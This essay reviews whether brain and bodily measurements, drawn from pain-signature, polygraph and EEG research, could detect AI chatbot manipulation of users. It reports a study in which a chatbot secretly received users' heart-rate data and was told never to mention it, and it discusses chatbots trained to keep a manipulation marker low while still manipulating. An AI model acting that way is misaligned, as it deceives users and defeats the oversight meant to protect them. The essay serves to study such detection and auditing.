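In *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain*, Wager, Atlas and colleagues (2013) first scanned the brains of 20 healthy people while a device heated a patch of skin on their forearms. For each person, they found one temperature that felt warm and three that hurt by different amounts, which averaged 41, 43, 45 and 47 °C. Each person received 12 ten-second bursts at every level and rated them on a nine-point scale.

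As in other decoding studies, a computer program learned a weight for each small cube of brain tissue, in this case within areas the researchers had chosen in advance. It set the weights so that the weighted activity added up to a number close to the person's rating. For people left out of the training, the predictions were off by about one point on average.

They then fixed the weights and applied them to three new groups:

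| What the signature had to tell apart | People | Painful heat it identified | Other state it identified | Correct when comparing two recordings from one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painful heat and warmth, on a different scanner | 33 | 93% | 93% | 100% |
| Painful heat and warmth | 40 | 85% | 78% | 93% |
| Painful heat and a photograph of an ex-partner | 40 | 85% | 73% | 95% |
| Painful heat and warmth, before a painkiller | 21 | 90% | 81% | 90% |

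The 40 people who saw the photographs had recently been through a break-up and still felt intensely rejected. Rejection is unpleasant and activates many of the same brain regions as painful heat, so a program that detected only unpleasantness would not have distinguished them. The signature mostly did, although 27% of the recordings made while people viewed their ex-partner's photograph still crossed the threshold for physical pain.

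The pain measure was more accurate when the researchers compared two recordings from the same person and asked only which showed more pain, because signal strength varies between people and scanners. The researchers had to set a new threshold for the second scanner, which had a stronger magnet. Someone investigating a single complaint about a chatbot would have only one recording, so they couldn't make this comparison.

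The last group received remifentanil, a powerful opioid, while the heat continued. At the peak dose, the signature's response fell by 53%, whether or not people knew they were getting the drug.

In all of these experiments, Wager and colleagues knew the skin temperature and could compare it with the person's rating and the scan. If someone gave 47 °C a low rating, the researchers at least knew that the device had worked. There is no comparable measure of manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulative cues, but that count can't fill the gap because it is only loosely related to the effect on people.

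### What else sets it off

Later tests gave weaker but still good results. *Common and distinct neural representations of aversive somatic and visceral stimulation* applied the signature to 18 studies, six of pain and 12 of negative emotion or demanding mental tasks. The signature correctly classified 73% of the painful cases and 92% of the others. Harrison, Hayen and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the specificity of the neurologic pain signature*, found that it also responds to breathlessness and to finger movements.

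Finger movements are not an obvious control for a pain marker, and this result took eight years to appear. A marker can pass every control its inventors think of and still respond to something they didn't consider. A marker of manipulation would need more controls, because people use chatbots for so many different things.

*The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain* argues more broadly that most of the brain activity that accompanies pain isn't specific to it, because sounds and touches that grab attention as strongly as a painful stimulus produce very similar EEG and fMRI responses. This is a stronger objection to measures of overall activity than to the signature, which relies on finer patterns within regions. Similarly, a chatbot reply that is simply surprising might produce much the same response as a manipulative one.

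### Can a scan overrule a person?

Hoeppli, Nahman-Averbuch and colleagues (2022), in *Dissociation between individual differences in self-reported pain intensity*, tested whether a brain scan could show who was in more pain. They applied 48 °C heat to 101 people, whose average pain ratings ranged from nearly 0 to 10 out of 10. The brain signature of pain appeared in everyone, but its strength was unrelated to their ratings (correlation 0.002). A new model trained on the same people did no better.

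The scanner was sensitive enough for the task. Within individuals, the signature distinguished 47 °C from 48 °C. The researchers also played a loud tone, and people who rated it as louder did show more activity in hearing areas of the brain.

*Effect sizes and test-retest reliability of the fMRI-based neurologic pain signature* (Han, Ashar and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar but milder pattern in 295 people. The signature's link with pain ratings was very strong from one burst of heat to the next in the same person (an effect size of 1.45) but only moderate between people (0.49). Han and colleagues conclude that the signature can't be used as a proxy for individual differences in pain reports.

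Hoeppli and colleagues argue against the explanation that people simply used the rating scale differently. The people who gave high ratings were no more anxious or depressed than the others, and they noticed smaller temperature increases above 43 °C than the least sensitive people did. These findings make it likely, but don't prove, that they really felt more pain.

Placebos raise the same dispute within one person. Han and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which placebo treatments moderately reduced the pain people reported (effect size 0.66) but hardly changed the signature response (0.07). People may only have been polite about the treatment, or they may have hurt less and the signature misses the part of pain that depends on expectation. *Distinct Brain Systems Mediate the Effects of Nociceptive Input and Self-Regulation* describes the signature as a marker for one component of pain,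 which fits the second explanation better.

Wager and colleagues hoped that brain signatures of pain might help to confirm it in patients who can't speak, or when there are reasons to doubt a report, but said that a signature couldn't rule pain out, since some people's pain may have an unusual basis in the brain. Hoeppli and colleagues urge great caution about using fMRI in legal disputes and keep to the clinical rule that "pain is what the patient says it is". On both views, a scan can support a complaint of pain but can't refute one. A company shouldn't expect a scan that finds no sign of manipulation to refute a user's complaint either, since a marker of manipulation would have a much weaker basis than the pain signature.

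### Ten spies among ten thousand

The polygraph has a longer history and a poorer record. It typically records breathing, sweating, blood pressure and heart rate while an examiner asks questions, and the examiner infers from the reactions whether the person is lying. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the evidence, mainly to judge whether the test could screen staff at government laboratories for spies.

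In laboratory studies, polygraph tests distinguish liars from truthful people better than chance. The National Research Council reviewed 52 sets of data from such studies and found a median accuracy index of 0.86. This index is the probability that a randomly chosen liar's results look more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person's, so guessing would score 0.5. But most of the liars had committed mock crimes and had little to lose, and the council thought accuracy would be lower in real investigations.

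Studies of real investigations had a worse problem, because researchers often had no independent way of knowing who had lied. If they relied on confessions, for example, a guilty suspect who passed the test might never be pressed to confess, so the test's error would be missing from the data.

To show what screening would involve, the reviewers imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a test with an index of 0.90, which was better than they thought the evidence justified:

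| Setting of the test | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive enough to catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
| Strict enough to avoid most false alarms | 2 | 8 | 39 |

At the sensitive setting, only one in 200 of the people who fail is a spy. At the strict setting, the test classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but declaring everyone loyal without testing anybody would be right 99.9% of the time. Bayes' rule makes such results unavoidable when spies are so rare.

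According to *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019), the polygraph's defenders argue that newer research puts its accuracy at 90% or better. Suppose 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, took a polygraph that caught 90% of spies and cleared 90% of loyal staff. Nine spies would fail, but so would 999 loyal employees.

Chatbots probably manipulate more than one user in a thousand, so screening conversations might work better than screening for spies, but it would still require a follow-up test. The reviewers note that doctors can use imperfect screening tests when a better, more expensive test is available for those who test positive, and the polygraph has no such follow-up. If a screen flags manipulation, someone can read the conversation and check the chatbot's claims.

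People can deliberately alter everything the polygraph measures, by physical or mental means. The reviewers worried most about trained spies, who have the strongest reasons to learn how. With manipulation, the person wearing the sensor is the possible victim, so the motive to cheat lies mainly with others, such as the company that makes the chatbot. If its chatbot had to pass a sweat test, the company could train it on whichever replies kept users calm, and the chatbot might then manipulate users in ways that keep them calm.

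The National Research Council found no serious effort at construct validation of the polygraph and "essentially no evidence" that it improved on other methods. It accepted that the test might deter wrongdoing or encourage confessions, but there was no evidence that people confessed more readily with a real polygraph than with an inert machine they believed was one. A measure can therefore be useful to whoever administers it without being valid, and sceptics have much the same worry about brain scans of chatbot users.

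*Pentagon seeks $30.3m for an AI lie detector to vet its staff* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a new attempt to add AI to the polygraph. After criticism from scientists and lawyers, the Pentagon agency responsible for security clearances said that its current polygraph research used no large language models, facial coding or voice analysis, but it didn't address other AI models meant to find deceptive patterns in language (Sternstein, 2026, *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?*). The agency has also been evaluating eye-movement systems, and Biometric Update reports that earlier tests on personnel in training gave mixed results.

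### A brain scan goes to court

Supporters of fMRI lie detection hoped to avoid the polygraph's problems by measuring the brain instead of sweat. Their best-known legal test involved Lorne Semrau, a psychologist accused of overcharging public health insurance for treating nursing-home patients. He wanted to show that he had acted in good faith, and Steven Laken, the head of the company Cephos, scanned him free of charge.

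According to the appeal court's opinion in *United States v. Lorne Semrau* (Stranch, 2012), Laken's laboratory studies typically had volunteers "steal" a ring or watch and then deny it. He reported accuracies of 86% to 97%, but conceded under cross-examination that a later study, of a mock sabotage, had reached only 71%. He also testified that the method misclassified truthful people as liars 60% to 70% of the time.

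Semrau had two scans on the same morning, about different charges. The first result was "not deceptive" and the second was "deceptive". He had complained of tiredness, so Laken shortened the questions for the second charge and scanned him again two weeks later. The result was "not deceptive", and Laken considered this third scan more valid. Tiredness may have made the second result wrong, but without an independent way to know whether Semrau was lying, nobody could tell whether the error was in the second scan or the third.

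A test that often classifies truthful people as liars might still be informative when it clears someone. But Laken agreed that the result covered all of Semrau's answers together, so Semrau could have lied on some of the most important questions and still passed. A single result for a whole chatbot conversation would have the same serious problem, because a long conversation may contain one lie among fifty helpful replies.

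The trial judge excluded the evidence, and the appeal court agreed in 2012. Nobody had properly examined the method in real cases, and Semrau was 63, older than anyone in Laken's studies. The trial court said that "the error rate of real life fMRI-based lie detection is unknown", as quoted in Stanford Law School's *fMRI Lie Detection Fails Its First Hearing on Reliability*.

Because evidence was lacking, Langleben and Moriarty (2012) proposed publicly funded trials at several research centres. A later review, *Lie Detection*, finds that physiological and neuroscientific methods help people detect lies, but that success rates remain well below the criminal standard of "beyond a reasonable doubt".

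### Getting the same answer twice

A marker of manipulation based on brain imaging would also have the general weaknesses of that method. Researchers measure test-retest reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 0 when differences between people's scores are mostly noise and 1 when the scores repeat perfectly. Han and colleagues cite a 2020 meta-analysis by Elliott and colleagues, which found that, across many fMRI tasks, the reliability of average activity in single brain regions was generally below 0.4.

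Low reliability limits how well a measure can predict anything about a person. With a reliability of 0.4, even a perfect underlying relationship would produce a correlation of only about 0.63, and a modest one could easily go undetected.

Whole-brain signatures do better if researchers collect enough data. The pain signature's reliability was 0.84 within a single day, with an average of about 70 bursts of heat per person. It needed at least 60 bursts for excellent reliability. Its reliability was 0.74 over five days with 30 bursts, but only 0.46 over a month with five bursts. The small number of bursts may explain the last figure more than the length of time does. *Affective neural signatures do not distinguish women with emotion dysregulation* reports that signatures of emotion scored 0.48 to 0.72 on a related measure, the consistency between parts of the same session.

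Heat still hurts the sixtieth time, whereas a user who has read sixty times that an offer ends tonight will have stopped believing it.

Small samples can also exaggerate published correlations. In a study of 20 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation is 0.2, every such study that finds a significant result in the right direction will report one more than twice as large, and those are the studies most likely to be published. The correlation of 0.49 in the sunscreen study was only slightly above this threshold.

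A 2003 study found differences in brain activity between six people who were highly sensitive to pain and six who weren't. Hoeppli and colleagues, who included the senior researcher from that study, found no such differences among 101 people, although they also used shorter bursts of heat.

Researchers may reach different results from the same data. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues asked 70 teams to test the same nine hypotheses on one fMRI dataset. No two teams analysed the data the same way, and on average about a fifth of them disagreed with the majority about each hypothesis. In a dispute over a chatbot, the company and its critics could each hire a competent, honest team and get the answer they preferred.

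In *Effect sizes in human functional neuroimaging*, Noble, Shearer and colleagues (2026) analysed 63 studies with 52,979 people and corrected for inflated estimates. When they related brain measures to psychological differences between people, more than 99% of the effects at individual brain locations had a Cohen's d below 0.2. A study would need over 16,000 people to detect even half of these effects.

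The survey did find larger effects when researchers compared the same people in two conditions, and larger still when they combined information from across the brain. Some of these effects were detectable with fewer than 25 people. The pain signature has both advantages, which helps explain why it works so well for comparisons within a person but so poorly for comparisons between people.

### Two chatbots or one user

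Like the transaction test, a bodily measure can be useful for comparing two designs even when it is nearly useless for showing what happened to a particular user.

In a hypothetical example, a developer randomly assigns volunteers to one of two chatbots and measures a bodily response that follows a bell curve. The table shows how many volunteers the developer would need for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the chatbots, and how often the developer could correctly guess from one person's response which chatbot they had used.

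| Difference between the chatbots, in standard deviations | Volunteers needed per chatbot | Correct guesses about one person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | About 400 | 54% |
| 0.5 | About 64 | 60% |
| 1.0 | About 17 | 69% |
| 2.6 | About 4 | 90% |

With a difference of 0.2, the developer could reliably tell the chatbots apart but would guess little better than chance about any individual. Even a correct guess wouldn't show that the chatbot had manipulated that person.

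Averaging explains much of the gap. According to *Quantifying cerebral contributions to pain beyond nociception*, two pain signatures together explained about 26% of the variation in ratings of single bursts of heat, but 89% when the researchers averaged over 25 bursts. A developer can average measurements from hundreds of users, which isn't possible for a court judging a single conversation.

### What a marker of manipulation would have to pass

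The history of pain and lie detection suggests a series of tests, roughly in this order:

1. Researchers choose a definition and label the conversations from facts they control, not from the recordings. If the definition turns entirely on a fact that users can't perceive, as with Anna's and Beth's deadlines, they should stop here.
2. They vary the strength of the manipulation, for example by hiding more or less of the information that users need, and check its effect on people separately. The transaction test could provide that check where the choice has a price. The marker should rise with the effect, as the pain signature rose with the heat.
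3. They compare manipulative conversations with honest ones that change people's minds just as much and are equally exciting, surprising and tiring. It is best to adjust the chatbots in pilot studies until their average effects match, since picking out matching users afterwards could leave two different kinds of people in the two groups.
4. They remove the manipulation without telling users, much as Wager and colleagues gave a painkiller secretly. The marker should fall even if users think nothing has changed.
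5. They fix the formula, the threshold and the analysis in advance, and independent teams try them on new people, subjects and chatbots. Those teams should include honest messages that the inventors didn't think of.
6. They measure reliability with as much data as real use would provide. If investigators will have one conversation per user, a good result averaged over sixty conversations doesn't count.
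7. They report how many unmanipulated users the marker would flag at realistic base rates, and whether it adds anything to reading the conversation and questioning the user.
8. Finally, they let someone try to beat it. A team with the incentives of a dishonest developer should train a chatbot to manipulate people while keeping the marker low, and other researchers should check whether people still make the same bad choices.

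## What recordings of people using AI have shown

Nobody appears to have tested a bodily marker of AI manipulation in these ways. Researchers have recorded people arguing with chatbots, reading AI health advice and looking at AI-generated faces, but they were nearly always studying trust, attention or mental effort. In the experiment closest to the question, researchers used people's bodily signals to try to help a chatbot change their minds.

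### A chatbot with access to heart rates

In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people argue with a chatbot while wearing a virtual-reality headset that recorded heart rate and pupil size. Each person chose four topics they had a clear view on, from areas such as education and the cost of living. They discussed each topic aloud for six to eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, which took the opposite side.

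In two of the four conversations, the researchers sent the chatbot a summary of how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied during their last turn. They also told it to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and never mention the signals. In the other two, it received neither the summary nor these instructions. Participants had one conversation of each type before they learned about the sensing, and one of each type afterwards.

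| | With sensing | Without sensing |
|---|---|---|
| Average persuasiveness rating before people knew (1 to 7) | 3.75 | 2.33 |
| Conversations after which people moved towards the chatbot's view | 25 of 47 | 12 of 46 |
| Conversations after which people moved away from it | 6 of 47 | 6 of 46 |
| Chatbot replies containing a question mark | 68% | 92% |

Across all four conversations, sensing was associated with an extra shift of 0.57 points on a seven-point scale towards the chatbot's view. The 95% confidence interval is 0.06 to 1.07, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to large.

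It is also unclear what caused the shift, because the signals always came with extra instructions. In a pilot, four judges compared replies written with the signals, the instruction to use them, both or neither. They saw the chatbot adapting to emotion in 99.6% of judgements when it had both, 15% when it had only the instruction and 3% when it had only the signals. The combination changed how the chatbot wrote, but the judges didn't check whether it had read anyone's emotions correctly. The drop in questions suggests that it may simply have become more assertive. Giving the chatbot a stranger's signals with the same instructions would help to settle this. If it persuaded people equally well, the shift didn't depend on the participants' own heartbeats.

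After participants learned about the sensing, they rated the chatbot about a point less persuasive, and the advantage of sensing shrank to 0.33 points. The disclosure always came halfway through, so boredom may have lowered the ratings. Participants' opinions moved about as much as before. Knowing about the sensing didn't make it easy to spot. One participant said, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it."

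Participants knew that the chatbot was arguing against them, but in the first two conversations they didn't know that it could use readings from their bodies. On the hidden-influence account, the sensing conversation may therefore count as manipulation if the chatbot also exploited a weakness, but nobody checked whether it did. The evidence that the influence was hidden comes from the experimenters' instructions. Wei and colleagues did not report whether heart rate or pupil size differed between people who changed their minds and people who didn't.

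Using physiological measurements to persuade someone is a different problem from using them to test whether someone was persuaded. A car salesman may close more sales by watching customers' faces, but that doesn't mean anyone could look at photographs of those faces and tell which customers he cheated.

### Trust in health advice and music recommendations

In *Understanding trust toward human versus AI-generated health information*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) recorded gaze, heart activity, skin conductance and skin temperature in 40 people. Participants read health information from either human professionals or a language model, with each text labelled as human or AI. The researchers deliberately mislabelled some texts without telling participants that labels could be wrong. Participants trusted the model's texts more than the professionals', but they trusted texts labelled as human more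 than those labelled as AI.

A program trained on the recordings correctly identified whether someone had reported high or low trust 73% of the time. The researchers used sensors partly because people's reports of trust can be biased, for example when people give the answer they think is approved. But they trained and scored the program on those same reports, so it would have learned any bias in them. To show that the recordings added information beyond the reports, they would have needed another outcome, such as whether people followed the advice.

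The program also identified who had written the text 65% of the time, perhaps because the model and the professionals wrote differently, which would affect readers' eye movements. Anyone could look for such differences in the texts themselves.

A good health service wants people to trust accurate advice, so trust isn't the same as manipulation. The false labels are closer to manipulation, because they deceive a reader who trusts a model's text more after being told that a doctor wrote it. But the human label raised trust whether or not it was true, just as the deadline worked equally well on Anna and Beth.

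In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data*, Cheung, Shih and colleagues (2025) recorded EEG and pupil size in 30 people who had already rated a set of songs, so the researchers knew their preferences beforehand. Three recommendation systems, which were right 80%, 50% or 20% of the time, predicted whether the person would like each ten-second excerpt before it played. People's ratings fell by 0.78 points on a nine-point scale when a system wrongly predicted that they would dislike a song, and rose by 0.55 when it wrongly predicted that they would like one.

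The false predictions therefore changed the judgements people reported. A useful marker of this influence should have differed between songs that followed a false prediction and songs that followed a true one, but the researchers detected no such difference in the EEG. Theta waves at the front of the head varied with the system's overall reliability. Pupil size depended on the combination of system, prediction and song, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. When the most accurate system had predicted dislike, pupils were wider for liked songs than for disliked ones according to the text, but narrower according to a figure caption.

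### False labels and false sentences

Two EEG studies tested people's responses to false information about or from AI, using material whose truth the researchers knew.

Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, showed 30 people real and AI-generated faces. Each face was labelled "Made with AI" or "Made by a human", or had no label, and some labels were false. The researchers report that false labels produced a larger P3, a brain wave that appears about 300 to 500 milliseconds after an image and which they associate with re-evaluating it. But the 95% interval for the difference, from −0.02 to 0.36 microvolts, includes zero. They also compared false labels with no label, but isolating an effect of falsehood requires comparing false labels with true ones.

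Their gaze results are firmer. Each pause of the eyes was about 5% shorter when a face had a label, and people's eyes paused about 4% more often on AI-generated faces with a label than on those without one. Some of the extra pauses may have been glances at the label in the corner. The eye tracking is good evidence that labels changed how people looked at the faces, but it can't show whether people believed the labels.

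In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested a more serious kind of falsehood, "hallucinations", which are plausible but untrue statements made by language models. They showed 27 people photographs, each followed by a sentence a model had written about it, and asked whether the sentence matched the photograph. Half of the sentences contained an error. Participants answered correctly 84% of the time.

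The researchers trained several classifiers to tell true sentences from false ones using EEG. They rated the classifiers on the accuracy index used for polygraphs, where guessing scores 0.5. The classifiers scored between 0.85 and 0.98 when participants had noticed the error, but only between 0.49 and 0.57 when participants had missed it.

The EEG therefore detected a falsehood only when the participant had already reported it by pressing a button. If manipulation works the same way, the sensor would miss it in people who hadn't noticed the influence, which is the worst case for the hidden-influence account.

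That conclusion needs some caution because the accuracy figures imply that each person missed only about seven of the 60 false sentences, which leaves very little data about being fooled. The classifiers also failed to tell noticed errors from missed ones. If missed errors produced the same brain activity as true sentences, this should have been nearly as easy as telling noticed errors from true sentences. The classifiers may have had too few missed errors to learn from.

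Even the successful result may not carry over to ordinary use. Participants were looking for errors, whereas a user asking a chatbot about language courses doesn't normally check every word for lies. The classifiers may have learned to detect the brain activity that occurs when someone finds what they are looking for.

### Praise, jokes and conversation

Peters, Ohlsen and colleagues (2026), in *Altered neural processing of evaluative feedback from presumed conscious AI*, came fairly close to testing flattery, an obvious way for a chatbot to win someone over. They recorded EEG from 40 people who received positive, negative and neutral feedback about themselves. Participants believed the feedback came from another person, from ChatGPT or from "AICA-2", supposedly a new AI capable of conscious processing, but all of it was actually random.

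Praise produced a larger brain wave than criticism, starting about 400 milliseconds after a word, and feedback from the supposed human produced a larger one than feedback from either AI. The difference between praise and criticism did not depend on the supposed sender. An earlier response, over the left side of the head, differed between AICA-2 and ChatGPT, although people rated feedback from the two as about equally arousing. This is one of the few cases in which a recording of people using AI showed a difference that ratings did not show. But the experiment included no deserved praise for comparison, so it can't separate the brain's response to flattery from its response to praise in general.

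Other studies have less to do with persuasion than it may seem. In *A funny companion* (2025), people read jokes that they thought an AI companion or another person was typing to them, but the experimenters had scripted the whole exchange. *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI* (2026) involves speaking with an AI system, but "agreement" there means how well the last word of a sentence matches what the listener expected. For example, "Before cooking, the woman had to clean the grease" counts as medium agreement because the expected word was "stove". A decoder trained on such sentences wouldn't show whether someone had come to agree with an argument.

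None of these studies measured manipulation:

| Study | What the researchers studied | Did the recordings add to people's answers or choices? |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Persuasion, with the signals as an input | Not tested |
| Sun and colleagues | Trust | Not shown, because reported trust was the reference answer |
| Cheung and colleagues | Trust and enjoyment | Not shown; EEG did not distinguish true from false predictions |
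| Mitrevska and colleagues | Attention and evaluation | Gaze showed how people explored the faces, not what they believed |
| Zhu and colleagues | Noticing errors | No, the EEG worked only where the answer already revealed the error |
| Peters and colleagues | Attention to praise and criticism | Slightly, for beliefs about the sender |

### Scoring text with predicted brain responses

Some developers use models to predict brain responses instead of recording volunteers. TRIBE v2, which Meta released in March 2026, was trained on fMRI recordings of people watching films and listening to podcasts, and it predicts how a brain would respond to a text, sound or video. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026) reports that the model's predictions reproduce several classic findings, such as which regions respond differently to sentences about emotional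 and physical pain. In *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?* (2026), its predictions matched the direction of 11 of 14 effects from earlier scanning experiments, though it seemed better at predicting perception than engagement with a task.

In the open-source project *Tribe*, the programmer iota31 used these predictions to give content a manipulation score out of ten. The original formula compared "emotional" brain networks with "rational" ones. When it failed, iota31 wrote another, based partly on Falk's research on persuasion.

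| Test | Result | Result expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 25 pairs of manipulative and neutral texts, original formula | Manipulative text scored higher in 40% of pairs | 50% |
| The same pairs, new formula | 84% | 50% |
| The same pairs read aloud by a computer, new formula | 28% | 50% |
| 2,915 film dialogues, new formula | Accuracy index of 0.47 | 0.5 |

The 84% is weaker evidence than it looks, because iota31 had already seen the original formula fail on the same 25 pairs. The new formula also gave nearly the opposite result when a computer read the texts aloud. iota31 explained the failure on film dialogues by saying that manipulation between people differs from manipulation in the media. If so, the method may also fail on chatbot conversations, which are more like dialogues than news articles.

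iota31 then trained a classifier directly on the predicted brain activity. It scored 0.91 on the pairs but 0.41 on propaganda in news articles, and the programmer concluded that the system isn't a manipulation detector. That candour is useful, because the earlier 84% would have made a good advertisement.

Another problem with the new formula, which better data wouldn't fix, was that it treated high predicted activity in a region associated with valuing things as a sign of persuasion. Given Falk's results with honest sunscreen announcements, even a perfect version might give a good health campaign a high manipulation score.

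More fundamentally, the test doesn't measure anyone's brain. TRIBE v2 calculates its prediction from the content, so Anna's and Beth's identical messages would get identical scores. An ordinary text classifier has access to the same words. Predicted brain responses might still help a program organise the text, but researchers would have to show that they improve on such a classifier.

Other tests give reason for caution about predicting behaviour. Sahu and Pandey (2026) used the original TRIBE to predict brain responses to 48 videos and found no evidence that stronger predicted responses marked the moments viewers replayed most (*A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay*). *EmoMind* (2026) reports that TRIBE v2's predictions preserved information about the emotion in each video clip but not the pattern of differences between clips. An investigator comparing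 two chatbot replies would rely on such differences.

### Recording a real conversation

The laboratory studies avoided most of the conditions that make chatbot conversations hard to record. Zhu and colleagues showed sentences one word at a time, for three-quarters of a second each, about a third of normal reading speed. This let them match each piece of EEG to a word. They acknowledge that their set-up didn't fully capture natural reading, movement or multitasking.

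Longer recordings require more preparation. *The Vibe Paradox* (2026) recorded EEG while people spent 20 minutes on each programming task with AI. Before each task, the researchers spent five to eight minutes fitting the headset and another six recording EEG during mental arithmetic, eye movements and rest. The eye-movement recording helps software remove voltages produced by the eyes. They also didn't ask participants to think aloud, because talking would have added to the participants' mental load. Typing adds muscle activity and frequent glances at the keyboard, so an EEG from an ordinary chat would need even more cleaning.

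One way around this is to measure people before and after a conversation. *Human-like, Animal-like, or Object-like?* describes this design for live conversations with a virtual doctor, using changes in heart-rate variability (the variation in time between heartbeats). The design is suited to comparing whole conversations, but it can't identify which reply caused a change.

Personalised replies are harder to study because researchers usually average responses to the same message, and a chatbot may write something different for everyone. They could group replies by tactic, using the manipulative cues that Akbulut and colleagues counted, and average the responses to each tactic, such as false urgency or appeals to guilt. But the replies would still differ in length and layout. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) reports that people pay more attention to the beginning of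 a reply than to the rest, and go back over short replies more. A deadline in the opening line would therefore attract more attention than one at the end, even if both were equally honest.

Some influence may also build up too slowly to appear in one session. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes*, 52 people chatted with a friendly AI for five days and spent another period writing a journal. They rated technology as more empathetic after the chats than after the journal (68 against 52 on average), but their trust in chatbots was about the same after both. The researchers measured these attitudes with questionnaires. To track such a change with a heart-rate sensor, they would have to separate it from the effects of coffee, exercise and poor sleep over the five days.

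Records of what people do work much better for long conversations than bodily measures do. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), researchers planted misinformation in a chatbot's answers and measured how much of it ended up in people's finished work. People who relied most on the chatbot kept returning to its answers, while those who relied on it least read the task carefully and worked more independently after checking. Planting an error doesn't test every form of manipulation, but a bodily measure would have to improve on a method that already offers a known falsehood, a measurable effect and behaviour that software can record without electrodes.

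### Auditing and steering

A company that can measure which replies make users tense could use the same sensors and much of the same software to protect users or to sell them more.

Some of these uses are helpful. *From Gaze to Guidance* (Maes and Amores, 2026) tested an assistant that used eye movements to work out where people had struggled with a text. In a study of 36 people, it improved recall compared with a text-only assistant, although participants described problems when it misread their gaze. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) tracked the eyes of 24 people judging chatbot replies and suggested using such data to align models with people's preferences. Training on these signals could make a chatbot clearer, but could also teach it to hold people's attention.

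Predicted brain responses can also be used as targets. The marketing blog post *How I turned Meta AI's brain scanner model* describes a tool that has an AI model write up to 20 titles for a web page, then ranks them by the brain response TRIBE v2 predicts. *NeuroVolve* (2025) describes evolving images towards a brain response that the user has chosen. Whether or not these tools work well, developers could use a manipulation score as the target with few changes.

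Live sensing adds a feedback loop, which *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (Rosenberg, 2026) compares to a thermostat. A thermostat measures a room's temperature and adjusts the heating until the room reaches the target. An AI salesperson could measure a customer's gaze, pupils and heart rate and adjust its pitch until she bought the product. The trial by Wei and colleagues is an early, crude version of this loop, and *Establishing a real-time biomarker-to-LLM interface* describes a general pipeline for sending live heart-rate data to a language model. The sensor could be useful to the seller without being a valid test for manipulation, as long as it helped slightly more often than it misled them.

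Rosenberg proposes banning real-time loops in which AI agents optimise their persuasive effect on a person. He would also limit emotional profiling and require companies to tell users whenever they monitor emotional or physiological reactions.

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere, it generally requires organisations using emotion recognition to inform the people exposed to it. The Act's definition of emotion recognition covers emotions and intentions inferred from biometric data, but not physical states such as pain or fatigue. A shopping chatbot that waited until a customer was tired might therefore fall outside these rules, although the Act's ban on harmful manipulation could still apply.

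Telling people about the sensing may also be too weak a safeguard. In the trial by Wei and colleagues, people thought less of the chatbot's arguments after they learned about it, but there was no sign that their opinions moved less. The researchers recommend showing users when a chatbot is using their signals and letting them turn this off without losing the service. Turning it off should remove both the signals and the instructions to act on them. They also recommend a log of which signals the chatbot received and what it was told to do with them. That log would probably give an investigator better evidence of manipulation than the signals themselves.

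Privacy law restricts how the recordings can be used. The EU's data protection rules limit the reuse of personal data for purposes incompatible with the original one, which should make it harder to use recordings from a safety audit for sales training. California treats neural data as sensitive and lets consumers limit how businesses use it. Its definition covers measurements of the nervous system but excludes information inferred from non-neural data, so a mood guessed from someone's typing wouldn't count.

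These rules protect the person who was recorded, but a developer can also misuse results that identify nobody. Even if an outside auditor keeps the recordings and reports only average stress scores, a company can submit many versions of its chatbot and keep the one that sells the most courses with an acceptable score. The auditor can make this harder by limiting how many versions the company can submit.
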